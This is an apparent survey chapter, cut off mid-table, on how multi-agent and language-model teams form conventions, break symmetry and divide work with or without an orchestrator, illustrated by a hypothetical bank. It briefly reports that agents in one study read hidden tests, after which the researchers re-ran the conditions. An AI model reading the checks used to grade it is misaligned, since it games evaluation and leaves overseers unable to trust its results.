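Engineers can teach agents conventions through reinforcement learning, in which agents try actions and an algorithm adjusts them to earn more reward. The dominant approach to cooperative learning among several agents, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm can use information about the full situation and every agent's actions. Once deployed, each agent acts on its own observations and memory. Planning for separate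 agents is still hard, but it happens during training, when nobody is waiting for a decision.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, applied the approach to small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each soldier. Their method, also called QMIX, works like this:

1. Each agent has a neural network that gives a value to each of its possible actions, using only what that agent has seen and done.
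2. A mixing network combines the values of the actions that the agents took into a single value for the team. Its weights depend on the full state of the game, which no agent can see.
3. The algorithm compares this team value with the reward the team received plus the estimated value of its next position. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error.
4. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network. Each takes the action to which its own network gives the highest value.

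The last step works because of a condition on the mixing network. If Q_tot is the team's value and Q_a is the value that agent a gives to its action, then

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

QMIX never lets the mixing network's weights go below zero, so the team's value never falls when one agent's own value rises. If each agent picks the action with its highest value, together they therefore choose the combination with the highest team value. For ten agents with five actions each, the algorithm can find that combination by comparing 50 values instead of nearly 10 million.

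In the StarCraft battles, QMIX learned faster and performed better than agents that learned independently. It also beat an earlier method that added up the agents' values. A longer version of the paper, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares the mixing network to a manager that coordinates learning. The equivalent at the bank would be a director that trains the instances and leaves before they start work.

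### When training misses the best combination

Sometimes an agent's best action depends on what another agent is doing at the same moment. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that QMIX can't represent such cases exactly. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem using a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Other agent picks A | Other agent picks B | Other agent picks C |
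|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent picks B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent picks C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The team does best when both agents pick A. Switching from B to A gains 20 if the other agent picks A, but loses 12 if it picks B. Under QMIX, each agent has one value for A and one for B. If its value for A is higher, the condition requires that switching from B to A never lowers the team's value, whatever the other agent does. So no values that meet the condition can reproduce this table.

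When Son and colleagues trained QMIX on the game, it estimated the team's payoff when both agents chose A at −8.08, close to the average of the five payoffs that involve an A. Both agents therefore avoided A and earned 0, when choosing A together would have earned 8.

The condition doesn't force this mistake. A table with 8 when both agents choose A and −6 everywhere else would meet it and lead both agents to choose A. It would also fit the true payoffs slightly better, with a total squared error of 288 instead of about 320. Training probably missed this table because the agents explored at random. Against a random partner, A earns −5.3 on average and B earns −4, so A looks worse from the start.

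Son and colleagues' method estimates the team's value with a network that doesn't have to meet the condition, then trains the agents' values so that each agent's highest-valued action is its part of the best combination. This method found the two A's. Son and colleagues also tested the methods on a hunting game in which predators earned a point for catching prey together but lost points if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, agents trained with QMIX learned to run away from the prey. Their method did better, although one of its two versions also failed at the largest penalty.

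Central training can therefore make a whole team too cautious, even when the training algorithm has full information. The bank's instances might learn never to change a shared function because most of their random early attempts broke something.

### Partners from another training run

Agents that learn together can also develop conventions that nobody else understands. Researchers often study this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team has to play cards of each color in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. Players can give a limited number of hints, each pointing out all the cards of one color or number in a partner's hand. Good teams give hints a meaning beyond the literal one, so "these are blue" might also mean "play the one on the left".

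Agents play with their training partners in self-play and with agents from another training run in cross-play. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 pairs of agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting point and the network design. They started with SAD, a strong existing method.

| Training method | Average score in self-play | Average score in cross-play |
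|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents played almost perfectly with the partners they had trained with, but very badly with one another's partners. In one of the unfamiliar pairings, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

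Hu and colleagues' remedy, Other-Play, shuffles the names of the colors separately for each agent during training. An agent can't learn that blue means "discard" if its partner may see the same cards as red. The method favors strategies that still work when partners make arbitrary choices differently. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers choose among ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine, but agents from separate training runs settle on different ones. Choosing among the nine at random earns 0.11 on average, so Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever and earn 0.9.

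Card prediction trains agents to predict whether each of their cards is safe to play or discard, which encourages them to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

Other-Play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an agent trained using both additions and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. The self-play agent did much worse with people than with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, with which it had scored 20.99.

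Shuffling colors can't remove every private convention, since an agent can still use a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card". Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can leave several equally good but incompatible strategies, with no reliable way to choose between them. A tie-breaking rule solves the formal problem, but they point out that researchers in this field were trying to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking. The bank has no reason to avoid it, because it controls all its instances and can give them any rule it likes.

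More recent evidence suggests that independent programmers could use Other-Play successfully. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 11 competent versions of Other-Play that differed in technical details and tested them in another cooperative game, Yokai. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for agents from separate runs of the same version. But the same team made all the versions and tested only one game.

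Copies of one model are like self-play partners because they share weights and therefore learned conventions. That advantage could disappear if the bank upgrades half of its instances. The old and new versions might each work well with their own copies but give different meanings to the same mark in the shared list of faults.

### What language models assume about each other

Language models learn from human writing, which gives even separately trained models some common conventions. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), one copy of Grok 3 Mini played Hanabi in teams of o4-mini. Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 when playing with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own. The mixed teams scored between the two, without the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw, although the evidence is preliminary. The best language models in these tests still averaged only about 15. *Zero-Shot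 Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced people score above 20 and the best specialized agents above 24.

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on simpler games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or spend 5 points to remove the wall between them. Either player can also quit for a point or less. If the players have agreed on what the light means, they can earn 10 points every time. Without an agreement, the best choice is to remove the wall, which guarantees them 5 points.

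Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so its copies understood each other. But GPT-5.2 read Gemini's light as "dog". In their written reasoning, both models called their own reading the usual or natural one, much like Burge's islanders.

Hayler and colleagues then told the models that the other player was an identical instance, and the models did worse. According to the argument about copies, they should have done better, since each could ask what it would do in the other's place. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but now it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell which animal it was. GPT-5.2 acted as if its copies shared a convention that they didn't have.

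Newer models haven't clearly solved this. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

A written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game. With the rule in their instructions, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 earned 5 points every time. But the rule lowered scores in a similar ten-round game, where players could learn from early rounds what a signal meant. Without the rule, Grok's copies averaged 96 points out of 100 and GPT-5.2's averaged 83. With it, both took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50.

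The bank could do better than either by writing "light on means cat" in every instance's instructions. Hayler and colleagues rule this out because they are studying agents whose makers can't agree on such details in advance. For copies with one owner, a single sentence like this is enough, as long as the owner knows the question will come up.

### Conventions without a leader

Instances can also develop a convention while they work. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with groups of 24 agents running the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a group.

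Every group eventually settled on one letter. Three of the four models did so within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

Populations settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents started with no preference. With only Q and M available, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is not statistically different from half. The bias came from how they responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. Such differences gave M an early lead, which grew as more agents succeeded with it. Testing each agent alone, before it had any memories, would not have revealed this bias.

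The bias also affected how many agents it took to overturn a convention. Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter and then added agents that always used the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the added agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest. The 2% figure was for Llama 3, which they tested in groups of 48, so a single agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any added agents.

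The results suggest that the bank shouldn't leave important conventions to emerge by themselves, although these models are old and a choice of letter has no consequences outside the game. With ten letters to choose from, most early attempts fail, and in the bank each failure could cause a wrong bill. One faulty instance that keeps using an old date format might also lead the others to use it.

### Decisions made before the work starts

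When instances learn conventions in training, they receive central direction before they act instead of while they are acting. Suppose the bank's instances have all learned to give a shared function a new name whenever they change the unit it returns. The instance that switches to cents creates a new function, and the invoice program keeps calling the old one, which still returns euros. The customer who owes €12 gets a correct bill, although neither instance sent a message or waited for an order.

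A learned convention works less well in situations that training didn't include. For example, an instance might change the function that totals a day's payments so that the day ends at midnight in London instead of Frankfurt. It keeps the function's old name because the unit is still euros. The instance writing the daily report assumes that any important change would have come with a new name. Both follow the convention as they understand it, but one hour of payments can end up in the wrong day's total.

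The bank could add a sentence about time zones to every instance's instructions, but only after someone notices the problem. If the convention itself is bad, every copy has learned it, and the bank may have to retrain the model to remove it completely.

A director could handle the exceptions. If conventions settled 99% of the decisions that instances would otherwise refer to the director, the bank's thousand instances would send it one request a minute instead of 100. At one second per decision, it could serve almost 60,000 instances without being overloaded.

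This works only if instances recognize when a situation is new and ask. Hayler and colleagues' results are discouraging on this point. In one game, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that nothing favored either meaning of the light, then chose one anyway.

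## When identical copies make the same choice

When no convention covers a situation, an instance can still ask what it would do in another's place. According to the argument about copies, this should let them coordinate, but it helps only when they need to make the same choice. If the bank's instances lose contact, it can help them all pick the same server for their notes, but it doesn't help them divide up repairs, because each needs to pick a different fault.

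### Choosing the same thing

Without talking, people can often make the same choice by picking the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If two strangers can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, they often pick 1, 50 or 100.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to match another player, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups,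 as the argument about copies predicts.

Copies can still choose differently when two options stand out for different reasons. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, players could coordinate on the lever with the highest reward or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the marked lever in all six runs, so its copies would have matched. In a similar game, it chose the option suggested by the wording in three of six runs, so two copies would probably have matched about half the time.

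### Why identical copies can't take different roles

Better prediction doesn't help identical instances divide work, because however far ahead they think, they make the same choice. Suppose two instances see faults A and B, and each wants to repair the one the other leaves. If each predicts that the other will take A, both choose B. If both foresee this, both go back to A.

Computer scientists use the term symmetry breaking for getting identical units to behave differently. In 1980, Dana Angluin proved that identical machines in some networks can't do this by following a deterministic rule, which always gives the same output for the same input. Her result concerned the election of a leader. Suppose the bank's instances form a ring and want exactly one of them to become director. The chapter *Leader Election* gives a short proof that they can't:

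1. All the instances start in the same state.
2. In each round they send the same messages, so they also receive the same messages.
3. They then do the same calculation and end the round in the same state.

If one instance declares itself director, all the others do so in the same round. The proof covers every deterministic rule, so a more intelligent model would have the same problem.

A difference in position can be enough to break the symmetry. In a star network, the hub can tell that it has more links than any other unit and become the leader. Fokkink, in *Leader Election for Anonymous Networks*, points out that once there is a leader, every unit can get a name. Conversely, units with different numbers can agree that the one with the lowest number leads.

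Copies can also avoid making the same choice by using randomness, though this is not always reliable. In *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983), Douglas Hofstadter imagined a trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to one of twenty rational thinkers. Whoever sends a telegram wins, but only if exactly one person sends one. If they all reason alike and use no randomness, either all twenty send a telegram or none does. Their best shared rule is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only on a 1. Exactly one person then sends a telegram about 38% of the time.

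### A thousand copies and a thousand tasks

Suppose 1,000 of the bank's instances each pick one of 1,000 faults at random. The chance that nobody picks a particular fault is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.368.

On average, the instances therefore work on 632 faults and leave 368 untouched. About 264 of the 632 have two or more instances working on them. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when copies with identical inputs choose independently, they have the best chance of all choosing differently when each option is equally likely. Here that chance is about 1 in 10⁴³².

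If the first instance to pick a fault keeps it and the others choose again from those left, the instances need seven or eight rounds to cover all 1,000 faults. If each instance instead has its own number from 1 to 1,000 and takes the fault with that number, they cover all the faults in one round without sending any messages.

The program that starts the instances can assign the numbers by counting. This is only a small amount of central direction, because each number takes just ten bits and the program needs no information about the faults. It does this once, before the work begins, so instances never have to queue for its decisions.

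The numbers work only if every instance has the same list in the same order. If each instance's list is in its own random order, average coverage falls back to 632 faults. Sorting the list by file name would fix that. But if instance 7 crashes, no other instance repairs fault 7, and new faults need new numbers. A shared database where instances claim tasks can deal with both problems.

Instances can also number themselves. Each draws a random number, announces it to the others and takes its place in the sorted list. If 1,000 instances draw 12-digit numbers, the chance that any two draw the same one is about one in two million.

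In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) trained agents on a game in which two agents had to choose different actions. Agents without random numbers succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing, while agents that drew random numbers and used them to rank themselves succeeded every time. In a more complex battle game, replacing the ranking with ordinary random noise reduced the win rate to zero, which suggests that the agents needed to know one another's numbers.

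### Collisions among real instances

Language-model instances usually choose partly at random, but they can still be similar enough to make the same choice. In August 2026, Anthropic described an experiment in which 30 agents running the same model started building a game at the same time. Each could give its branch, a separate line of work on the code, any name, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop where agents had no guidance on subject matter, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

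Another of Anthropic's experiments had a more serious result than duplicate names, which are easy to change. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117, fewer than one in 20,000.

Similarity probably wasn't the only cause. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, and people in a hurry can also overload a system. But in a more varied group, some agents might have waited or asked less often. Numbered agents could have taken turns if they were willing to wait.

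Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than this, because they will have different backgrounds, and therefore different contexts, and won't all be Claude models. But it expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. The bank's instances are closer to those in the experiments, since they start with the same weights and instructions. They should collide most often at the start, before their contexts diverge.

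Instances working on different problems can end up on the same one when they move to a single large task. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents writing a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents didn't help.

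Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with an established compiler and the rest with the agents' compiler. The agents then ran into different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, though, so dividing the files didn't remove all the coupling.

### Tests of matching and dividing

Yuan and colleagues tested two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, a mid-sized open model, on both kinds of task. The copies had ten steps to take eight targets, such as colored balls, and chose at the same time without sending messages. In the dividing task, a copy could take a target only if the other didn't choose it. In the matching task, both had to choose the same target. A third task mixed the two kinds of target.

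One copy was labeled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Yuan and colleagues propose a method called Theory of Scene, in which each agent works out whether a target calls for matching or dividing. It then plans a division of labor for the whole team and takes the part that goes with its label.

| How the agents chose | Success at dividing | Success at matching | Success with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
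| Took the action that seemed most useful | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Predicted the other agent, then responded | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Used Theory of Scene | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Took the most useful action, with the targets listed in opposite orders | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Used Theory of Scene, with the targets listed in opposite orders | 99% | 93% | 83% |

Prediction helped the agents divide the targets, but they still failed more than a quarter of the time. They predicted each other's choices correctly only about 30% of the time when dividing, compared with more than 90% when matching, a task in which they would mostly have succeeded without trying. Seeing each other's earlier choices didn't make these predictions more accurate.

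Without labels, and with no randomness in the sampling, agents using Theory of Scene succeeded at matching every time but at dividing only 0.7% of the time. Calling them "A0" and "A1" raised success at dividing to 92.7%. But labels alone weren't enough. In a version with only colored balls, agents named Leader and Follower never succeeded at dividing when they had neither randomness nor a method for using their names.

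More random sampling was a poor substitute. At the highest setting tested, unlabeled agents succeeded at dividing 11.3% of the time, whereas two agents picking evenly at random from the remaining targets would finish within ten steps about 98% of the time. The copies chose randomly, but both still favored the same targets. If the bank wants an instance to choose at random, the bank should give it a random number generator instead of asking it to pick something random.

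Copies of stronger models can do better at choosing different actions from each other. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that the other players were running the same model. They scored each game from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 set at the outcome a standard prediction gives for players who don't coordinate. When two players had to choose different actions, several open models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

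Two copies with identical inputs couldn't reliably choose different actions. GPT-5.6 Luna's copies probably used some difference in their positions, such as one being Player 1 and the other Player 2. The open models also played in groups of four to six, where most scored below 0 in nearly every type of game with three actions. Sinishaw and colleagues didn't test the strongest models in groups because of the cost.

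Some models can work out how to break symmetry if they have several rounds. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in rings of 3, 5 or 11, where each agent tried to have a different color from its neighbors. With two colors and an odd number of agents, at least one pair of neighbors must have the same color. If all the agents start red and each switches to avoid matching its neighbors, they all turn blue, then red again, and keep switching forever.

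OpenAI's o3 detected the pattern and began to wait a turn before switching, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano stayed stuck. In a limited trial, GPT-5.1 produced a rule that only the agent with the smallest number should switch. But a simple program that gave each agent a 30% chance of updating its color each turn got closer to the best result than o3 on all three rings.

### What breaking symmetry doesn't fix

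The bank can therefore prevent most collisions with little effort by numbering the copies, having them draw at random or giving them different instructions. It has to be careful where it adds variety, because differences can stop copies from matching each other's choices. The opposite lists did this to Yuan and colleagues' agents when the agents had no method for dividing work.

None of these remedies corrects an error of judgment that the copies share. Suppose each numbered instance converts one file from euros to cents by multiplying by 100 and dropping everything after the decimal point. Most programming languages store 19.99 as a number slightly below 19.99, so a €19.99 bill becomes 1,998 cents instead of 1,999. If every instance overlooks this, all 1,000 files get the same bug, because the numbering assigns each file to an instance.

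Yuan and colleagues' agents made a shared error of this kind in another test. Five labeled copies harvested a resource that grew back each round if they left enough of it. Using Theory of Scene, they usually divided the half they could safely take. In some longer games, they could still split the harvest among themselves, but they divided the whole resource instead of the safe half and took nearly all of it in one round. In the two harder scenarios, half the runs had ended by round 12 in one and round 28 in the other, out of a possible 120.

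Letting copies talk to each other doesn't necessarily fix bad judgment either. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could have discussed their plans, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Varied instructions can help if they make instances approach a problem differently. For example, the bank could tell some instances to check converted amounts against real bills. But whoever writes the instructions has to guess what kind of mistake to look for.

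Using a second model may catch more mistakes, but the bank can't assume that the two models' errors will be independent. Yuan and colleagues cite research finding that even different models give strikingly similar outputs. In their own tests, agents that predicted each other had an average success rate of 71%, which rose to 84% when Qwen3.5-35B was paired with a model from another family but fell to 66% when it was paired with a smaller Qwen model. A different partner therefore helped only when it was also capable.

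## Orchestrators and peers compared in language-model teams

The copies in most of the matching and dividing tests had no director. Other experiments have given language-model agents the same work with and without one. The director, called an orchestrator, is an agent that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In a peer architecture, which has no orchestrator, agents coordinate the work themselves by messaging one another.

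### Five architectures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five ways to organize the work. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a merger has made one of its borrowers riskier. The question would pass through the five architectures like this:

1. A single agent reads the news, the company's filings and its accounts one after another, and keeps everything in one context.
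2. Independent agents work in parallel without communicating. A final step strings their answers together but doesn't compare them.
3. An orchestrator gives the news to one worker, the filings to another and the accounts to a third. It reads their results, can send them back for more, and writes the answer. The workers don't communicate with each other.
4. Peers work on the question, send each other their findings and revise their views over several rounds of debate, then settle on an answer.
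5. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other.

Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic under each architecture on four benchmarks, and eight of those models on two more, for a total of 260 configurations. The standard teams had three agents, plus an orchestrator in the architectures that use one. Every architecture had the same tools and about the same total number of tokens, so the agents in a team had to share the tokens that a single agent could use alone.

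### Where teams helped

The last three columns of the table give the change relative to a single agent. On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from a single agent's 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Teams of peers gained almost as much. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Orchestrator | Peers |
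|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web search | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Routine office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line work, teams with an orchestrator did 19.2% worse than a single agent.

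The agents' logs suggest why the results varied so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup to one worker, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. In financial analysis, the workers could read different sources at the same time, which gave the orchestrator useful findings to combine.

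The choice between an orchestrator and peers mattered much less than the task. On every task in the table, the two arrangements had success rates within about five percentage points of each other. For someone organizing a small team, it would be more useful to ask whether the work divides into separate parts than whether it needs a director.

Coordination also used up much of the token budget. A single agent averaged 7.2 reasoning turns per task. Independent teams took 58% more turns, peers 263% more, teams with an orchestrator 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. With about 4,800 tokens per task, a single agent could use roughly 670 tokens per turn, a team with an orchestrator 170 and a hybrid team 110. This hurts planning badly, because each step depends on careful reasoning about the earlier ones.

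Peers and orchestrators probably had similar overheads because the teams were small. Three peers form three pairs, and an orchestrator with three workers also has three links. In a large population, peers who all talked to each other would need far more links than an orchestrator, so the experiment can't show which architecture would have less communication overhead at that scale.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents bring diminishing returns once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than that description implies. Because results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, Kim and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of the six benchmarks treated as a cluster. The link between a single agent's success and a team's success survived, but that only shows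 that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. The term that would show extra agents helping less as the single agent improves was no longer significant. The 45% rule did fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work. On office work, however, peers improved on a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time.

A smaller test bears on Besiroglu's suggestion that a director could be more capable than its workers. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company in web-search teams. For all three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. The differences were only two to five percentage points, but they do not support spending most of a team's computing power on its director.

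### What the error figures measure

The best-known figures from this research seem to be much stronger evidence for a director. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary on Google's research blog, Kim and Liu (2026) reported that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, while an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. They described the figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake spreads to the final result.

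The revised paper defines the figures more narrowly, as estimates from each run's logs of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be task failure rates, because a single agent failed about 53% of the time and no team could fail 17 times as often. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. The estimates from the logs also didn't help predict which teams would succeed once the analysis included other measures of coordination.

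The types of error each team made are better evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes. Single agents left out facts they had established earlier at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 24% for independent teams, 11% for peers and 8% for teams with an orchestrator. The bank's director could catch this kind of mistake by reading two related changes together. Peers also caught many of these omissions, so much of the benefit came from having someone else read the work, whether or not that reader was in charge. Independent teams might have done better if their final step had compared the answers.

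### When a program assigns the tasks

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, looked at how quickly a team of one to five copies of a model could write 20 short Python functions. In one experiment, a program divided the functions among the agents before they started. In the other, the agents chose their own functions and could discuss their choices. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2.

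Some of the functions depended on earlier ones. In the easiest version, 18 of the 20 were independent. In the middle version, ten formed a chain, each needing the one before, and in the hardest, 16 did. Under Amdahl's law, the share of the work that can run in parallel limits how much extra agents can speed up a team. If that share is 90%, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. The limit falls to 1.7 times at 50% and 1.2 times at 20%. As the law predicts, the teams gained most on the version with the most parallel work, but even there they typically fell short of the limit. The exception was Claude, whose results didn't differ significantly from it.

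| | A program assigned the tasks | Agents chose their own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests during the work | 4 | 19 |
| Median gap between the slowest agent and the average | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

The typical team that chose its own tasks was slower than one agent working alone. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, started writing functions before the ones they depended on were ready, and chose the same tasks. In one run, three copies of Gemini claimed the same function in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.

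Much of the talk was useless. One copy of Claude sent the same message for 13 rounds in a row while waiting for an earlier function. In a run with Gemini, 45% of replies contributed nothing, including several that congratulated a teammate. Assigned teams also wasted effort when the work was mostly sequential, using an average of 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent to finish 1.13 times as fast.

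The published figures probably make self-organizing teams look better than they were. Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that reached the time limit and left out any that still didn't finish. Only self-organizing teams needed these repeats, 91 in all.

Choosing freely had one advantage, shown in the last row of the table. When an agent was slow, others could take the work it hadn't started, whereas under fixed assignment they had to wait.

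No agent directed the assigned teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues call centralized. A program that was given the dependencies between functions assigned each chain to one agent and the remaining functions to the agents in turn. The agents never had to wait for a decision, and the program didn't rely on reports that it could misinterpret. The result is good evidence for planning before the work starts, much like numbering the bank's instances, but it doesn't show that a live orchestrator would do as well. An orchestrator would have to discover the dependencies itself and answer questions during the work, although it could also move tasks away from a slow agent.

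### Putting one agent in charge

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, came closer to testing a live director. They studied 1,902 runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents wrote small programs from instructions divided among them. In some teams of up to eight agents, the researchers told one agent that it was the coordinator.

Naming a coordinator had little effect. Messages didn't concentrate on that agent, and its team wasn't reliably more successful. A coordinator should have been most useful when two agents had contradictory rules and someone had to choose between them. With four agents and free use of shared files, teams with a coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and teams without one in 12 of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Destefanis and Aste later found that agents had been reading the hidden tests. They repeated the most important conditions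 with the tests inaccessible to the agents, and teams of eight again performed about equally well with and without a coordinator.

However, only the coordinator's own instructions mentioned its role, so the other agents had no particular reason to wait for its decisions or obey them. The experiment shows that telling an agent it is the coordinator doesn't put it in charge, which is a weaker conclusion than that coordinators don't help.

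One of the failures suggests what a real director could contribute. The task was an invoice calculation with eight steps. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine of ten runs. With eight agents, each responsible for one step, all ten runs failed because the agents couldn't agree whether to round the amounts at every step or once at the end. They discussed it in every run, although the instructions contained the answer. In the smaller teams, one agent had written both the tax step and the final invoice step, so the question never arose between two agents. A director that read the instructions for both steps could have settled it, and so could a plan that gave both steps to the same agent.

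In a test published in August 2026, Anthropic gave the directing agents more authority. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a browser-based text fantasy game. Anthropic told some swarms to form their own teams and gave others a list of the teams they needed. In the rest, it made one agent the "CEO" and told the other agents to take assignments from the CEO.

The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing controls and events that moved too fast or too slowly for a human player. Because every swarm failed, the test can't show much about which one was better organized, and a CEO might still help agents that know how to make a good game.

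How the agents worked together depended heavily on the model they ran. To add code to the shared game, an agent had to open a pull request, a proposed change that the team could merge or reject. In swarms of 80, Claude Opus 4.6 agents opened 980 pull requests and Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876, but the teams merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents often worked on each other's files and still merged most of their changes.

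Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview therefore avoided divergence by making the agents' work less interdependent. That works until two parts of the game have to fit together. Sonnet 5's results suggest that agents can learn to handle interdependent work. However, a merged change shows only that the team accepted it, and the games were no better.

Local choice did well in another of Anthropic's tests, where the tasks depended little on one another. A group of 45 Mythos Preview agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws, using a shared forum and choosing where to look. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a fixed area to search, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the assigned areas, and inside those areas the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The group's advantage came largely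 from being free to search where flaws were easy to find. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so using both methods would make sense.

### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues' main experiments used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models far outperform. The researchers repeated the web-search test with three newer models.

| Model | Single agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
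|---|---|---|---|
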